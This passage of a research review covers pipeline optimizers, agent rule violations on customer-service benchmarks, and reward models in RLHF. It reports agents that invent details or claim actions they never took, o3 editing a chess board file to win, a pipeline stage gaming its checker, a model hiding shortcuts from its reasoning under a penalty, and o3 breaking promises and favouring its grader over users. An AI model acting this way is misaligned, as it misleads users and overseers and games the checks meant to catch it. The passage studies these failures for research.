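| Medical questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-document questions | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only one of these methods that improved all five pipelines, and it used about as many full runs as the others. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.9% over the best alternative, but for two tasks they did not compare Optimas with the highest-scoring alternative. Using the highest score in their results for every task gives an average gain of about 10.6%. On the medical questions, a method that only chose which language model each component used scored 67.9, close to Optimas.

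TextGrad lowered the score on four of the five tasks. On multi-document questions from the HotpotQA dataset, it lowered the score by 9 points here but raised it by 24 in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. The pipelines and models differed, so a team can't assume an optimizer that worked on one pipeline will work on another.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could assign credit by reading component outputs. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, scored the better output higher in 49.5% of pairs, no better than chance, while the trained rewards did so in 78.0%. This casts some doubt on methods that rely on written diagnoses. The concern applies somewhat less to GEPA, because the model that writes its diagnoses receives scores and feedback, and because GEPA discards any change that doesn't raise the score.

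The trained rewards also reproduce the final score's flaws. One gave higher scores to short answers because the final metric measured word overlap with the known answer, which penalized extra words. Optimas also changes one component at a time, so it can stop short of an improvement that requires changing two together. For example, if one module writes dates with the day first and the next reads them that way, switching only one to month-first dates breaks the pipeline, even if switching both would improve it.

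### Right outcomes from wrong steps

Training on the final result gives full credit to any run that ends well. Cao and colleagues examined how often agents broke the rules in successful τ-bench runs. They used GPT-5 to judge each run on six requirements, such as following company policy, reporting data accurately and taking the actions the agent told the customer it had taken. The table gives the results for retail tasks.

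| Agent | Runs completed | Completed without a violation | Tasks completed in all four attempts | Same, without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

A team choosing between Kimi and Mistral by task completion would pick Mistral, although 76% of Mistral's successes involved a violation. Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 sometimes promised a customer that it would do something but never called the tool needed to do it.

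Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 successes on airline tasks that the judge had flagged, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. This check could not reveal violations that the judge missed. Some of the successes were also artifacts of the benchmark, because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out.

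The percentages count all violations equally, however serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a similar audit of τ²-bench, found that Claude broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message in 128 of 140 runs. This usually makes no difference to the customer. In 11 cases, an agent did arithmetic in its text instead of using the required calculator. In one, it added $248 and $259 and correctly got $507, but doing harder sums this way could produce a wrong refund.

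Rezaeian and colleagues found many successes that followed an invalid call. In one BFCL test, Llama-4 Maverick worked from an unchecked plan and completed 148 of 200 tasks, but only 10 of them without an invalid call. Recovering from an error is useful, and a rejected call does little harm in a test environment, but it matters more when calls cost money or can't be undone.

### Gaming the success check

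An agent can also satisfy the check without doing the task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won normally, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the game environment by editing the file that stored the board. A score based only on who won would count those runs as successes.

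Sometimes one component learns to exploit the check while the others stay the same. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026) studied a pipeline whose stages select a tool, call it and write the answer. The 48 tasks came from BFCL, which has no written answers, so a correct call returned an instruction to reply with the word "CORRECT", which was the right answer to every task. The last stage learned to relay that word, and the differences in final success between training methods came from this stage rather than from better tool-call arguments.

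The same study also tested putting more training effort into the stages identified as causing failures. The strictest version of this method raised final success by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 13.2 when all stages got equal effort. But the last stage could raise the score by giving a constant answer, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach would produce better tool calls.

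### Google's penalty on written reasoning

One response to such problems is to train on the intermediate steps as well, though the result depends on what the training penalizes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer.

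According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

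This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since a reward for the final solution can encourage those by itself.

The penalty was a loss on an intermediate output, the model's reasoning, so the model could reduce it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. A decision loss would have depended on the finished solution, for example on whether it solved the problem properly or only passed the tests. The case is therefore evidence against correcting final-result training by penalizing what the model writes in its reasoning, because developers then lose a way to detect the shortcuts that remain. It isn't evidence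 that training on final results makes a model conceal its reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google avoids such penalties.

### Checking plans and calls before they run

Tool calls are easier to check than reasoning because software can compare each call with the database and the company's rules. A model can't pass this check by leaving something unsaid.

Rezaeian and colleagues tested having a language model check the agent's plan for missing tools, wrong arguments and unmet conditions before the agent calls any tool. The planner revises the plan until it passes. The table compares agents that followed checked plans with agents that followed unchecked ones. ToolSandbox is a benchmark in which calls change a simulated environment.

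| Benchmark and model | No invalid calls, unchecked | No invalid calls, checked | Tasks completed, unchecked | Tasks completed, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| BFCL, GPT-4.1 | 35% | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| BFCL, Llama-4 Maverick | 5% | 88% | 74% | 79% |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 | 48% | 94% | 69% | 63% |

The check removed most invalid calls but hardly changed the number of completed tasks. A team that measured only completion would have seen little reason to use it. The comparison also can't show how much of the benefit came from the checking itself and how much from the extra computation.

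On τ³-bench, the check had no clear benefit. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, it raised the share of runs without an invalid call by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0). It also added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans may go out of date as the customer replies, which a check at the start can't prevent.

*NOMOS* (2026) uses a gate to check every call as it happens against rules compiled from the company's written policy. If the agent tries to cancel a ticket that isn't eligible, the gate blocks the call and the agent can try something else. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the gate raised the agent's success rate and made its results more consistent. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts, divided by the success rate for a single attempt, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The success rate did not fall on tasks where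 the gate never blocked a call.

Results on retail tasks got slightly worse. The retail policy allows only one change per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer correct the address, with or without the gate. The gate enforces this rule but doesn't help the agent plan for it.

A gate can also block legitimate work. *NOMOS* reports that this problem is much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hostile text in a tool's output can hijack an agent. In some of its settings, a genuine request requires the same kind of call as the attack, and the gate lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points.

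## Reward models used to train language models

Software can check whether a tool call breaks a refund rule, but not whether an explanation is clear or a story is good. For tasks like these, developers ask people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores to train a second language model, known as the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is the upstream model here, and its scores determine how training changes the policy.

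A reward model r gives each answer a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual prediction loss, which Optimas also uses to train its component rewards, as

loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected answer) − r(chosen answer)))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the right choice a probability of 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

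Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, which make 45 pairs. One reward model ranks the worst answer first and the other nine in the right order, so it gets nine pairs wrong. Another ranks the best answer first but the worst second, which makes eight pairs wrong, and swaps two neighbors further down, which makes a ninth. Both models are 80% accurate, but a policy that maximizes the first model's score will give the worst answer, while one that maximizes the second's will give the best.

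### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A policy can learn slowly from a reward model even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Most RLHF uses policy gradient methods, which sample answers from the policy and make those with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. In the simplest case, the speed of learning is the product of the two probabilities and the difference in scores, which is 0.25 for the first model and 0.005 for the second. The policy learns 50 times more slowly from the second model, although both are perfectly accurate.

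Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. The time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

This holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. In the example, the variances are 0.25 and 0.0001, so the minimum time is about 14 times as long with the second model. The actual slowdown is larger because the theorem gives only a lower bound. The proof shows that low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

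Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But a reward model can also give widely different scores to answers the policy almost never writes and nearly equal scores to the likely ones, and putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't correct that. Because policies differ in which answers they are likely to write, the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

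Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly in training, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good answer far above everything else. These are extreme cases, and they don't imply that accurate reward models are usually bad for training.

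To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from Pythia itself. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
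|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM. But with longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

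After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and 0.94 for an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the squeezed one, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow, helps to make the accuracy correlation negative. A second experiment, with public reward models, showed that high variance isn't enough either. Training with the highest-variance model produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but not in true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

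Low variance in rewards can also come from the task. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy gave eight answers to each question, and for 57% of questions all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Even a reward that identified every correct answer would give almost no usable signal on those questions.

### Benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy is a better guide to its usefulness when no language model is trained on its scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with 16 answers per prompt. Scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

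The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using the common reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Reward models with very low scores did produce poor policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Policies performed much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a reward model on their own base model and prompts, using the recipe of a high-scoring one.

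Other studies have also found that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well the policy trained with it will perform. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's susceptibility to exploitation mattered more than its benchmark score. The policy tended to raise the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had comparable benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained with one kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed, even though both policies' reward scores rose steadily.

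Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, although some errors help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a best answer with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and many bad ones with −1. Suppose the policy gives the mediocre answer 30% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, so its average reward is −0.44. In their simplest model of training, each answer is pushed up at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. The rate is 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.014 for the best, so the mediocre answer crowds out the best one, and training can stall at the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, training pushes up only the best answer.

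Shang and colleagues used this theory to design a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to reinforce them. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. The measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

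In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges, language models that read two stories and name the better one. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once. But training with the judges that answered at once produced better policies in seven of eight settings, according to a larger evaluation model. The average lead, measured at each policy's best point, was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Accuracy was a poor guide even within one training run, where a reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version at 82.3%.

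### Overoptimization

A policy can improve at first and then get worse as training continues, while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized against those, and tracked the gold score. They found that it followed

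best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. For best-of-N, that divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which happens when N is about 150. When N is 22,000, the gold score falls to 0.75.

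Choosing the answer with the highest score also favors answers that the reward model overrates. If each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true quality, only half of any gain in the score is real. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error would slow improvement but never reverse it. The decline must have another cause, such as the policy moving toward unfamiliar answers that the reward model systematically misjudges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the problem as a decision based on a misspecified model, made worse by distribution shift that the policy causes.

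Later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The policy's score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score used in training rose to 72%.

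Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced overoptimization but couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Developers should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M. A smaller K gives up some of the available improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The rule also implies sharply diminishing returns from more data. Ignoring constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

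Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so these data are stronger evidence that the score grows slowly than that it follows √log M exactly. They also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so it is unclear whether the rule holds when the policy itself is trained.

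### Judging reward models by the policies they produce

The most direct remedy is to train a policy with each candidate reward model and compare the policies. This would have led Raychev and colleagues to the 79.2% judge. It takes a lot of compute, because every candidate needs its own training run, and the result depends on when the run stops. In one of their comparisons, the policy trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the untuned judge was at 542. A team that compared only the final policies would have picked the untuned judge, even though its policy had the lower peak.

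An option that takes less compute is a benchmark whose scores predict policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the results of best-of-N and PPO than other benchmarks' scores do. But Razin and colleagues' theory implies that no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

Developers can also train the reward model on the outcome. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method with two levels. The lower level trains the policy to maximize the reward, and the upper level adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy better matches human preferences. This is decision-focused training, with policy training in place of the route optimizer. The method did better than two earlier ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes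 a lighter method that repeatedly updates the reward model during training with information from the policy, so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same weakness throughout the run.

Reward models may not always need frequent updates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* kept its reward fixed for 100 training steps and compared it with an answer key on all 25,600 of the policy's answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward. This check relied on questions with known answers, so it wouldn't work for stories or advice.

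### When the final score is also a model

Most of these experiments don't directly measure what people want. They use another model's score as the "true" quality, so a policy that looks better may only be better at getting high scores from that model. Raychev and colleagues trained their evaluator on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs of human-written stories. They didn't measure how well it agreed with people about the policies' stories. A different model compared outputs from two of the settings. In 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split, it chose the output from the policies trained by judges that answered at once.

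In one setting, 94% of the stories that such a policy produced at its peak began with the same line. An evaluator shown only two stories at a time can't easily detect this repetition, and training a reward model on its verdicts wouldn't correct it.

Using several evaluators reduces the risk that one model's quirks determine the result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if three leading models from different developers all judge that it is. Each model scored about 80 out of 100 against human graders on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy. That is similar to how well human graders agree with one another. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference but not as the truth, because all three models could make the same error.

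### Following the grader instead of the user

A policy may also learn to produce whatever its grader rewards, whether or not users or developers want it. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, this policy behaves the same way as one that tries to do what they intend, so the final score can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behavior to imitate.

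Their basic measure is

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

with users always preferring the opposite. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

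They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Results changed little in comparisons that didn't involve the grader, so the trend wasn't a general increase in obedience to the documents.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

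| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in a test where the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports.

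These results come from a single training run and don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents described an automated code grader, not a reward model trained on human preferences, so the study doesn't show how strong the effect would be in ordinary RLHF. But it does show that good behavior can depend on how the grader is described. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, and an evaluation under that condition alone would have made it look more honest than the early version.

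Højmark and colleagues warn that this could also make such a model harder to correct. If developers penalize broken promises, the model may learn only that the current grader rewards honesty, and it could break its promises again under a grader that rewards something else.
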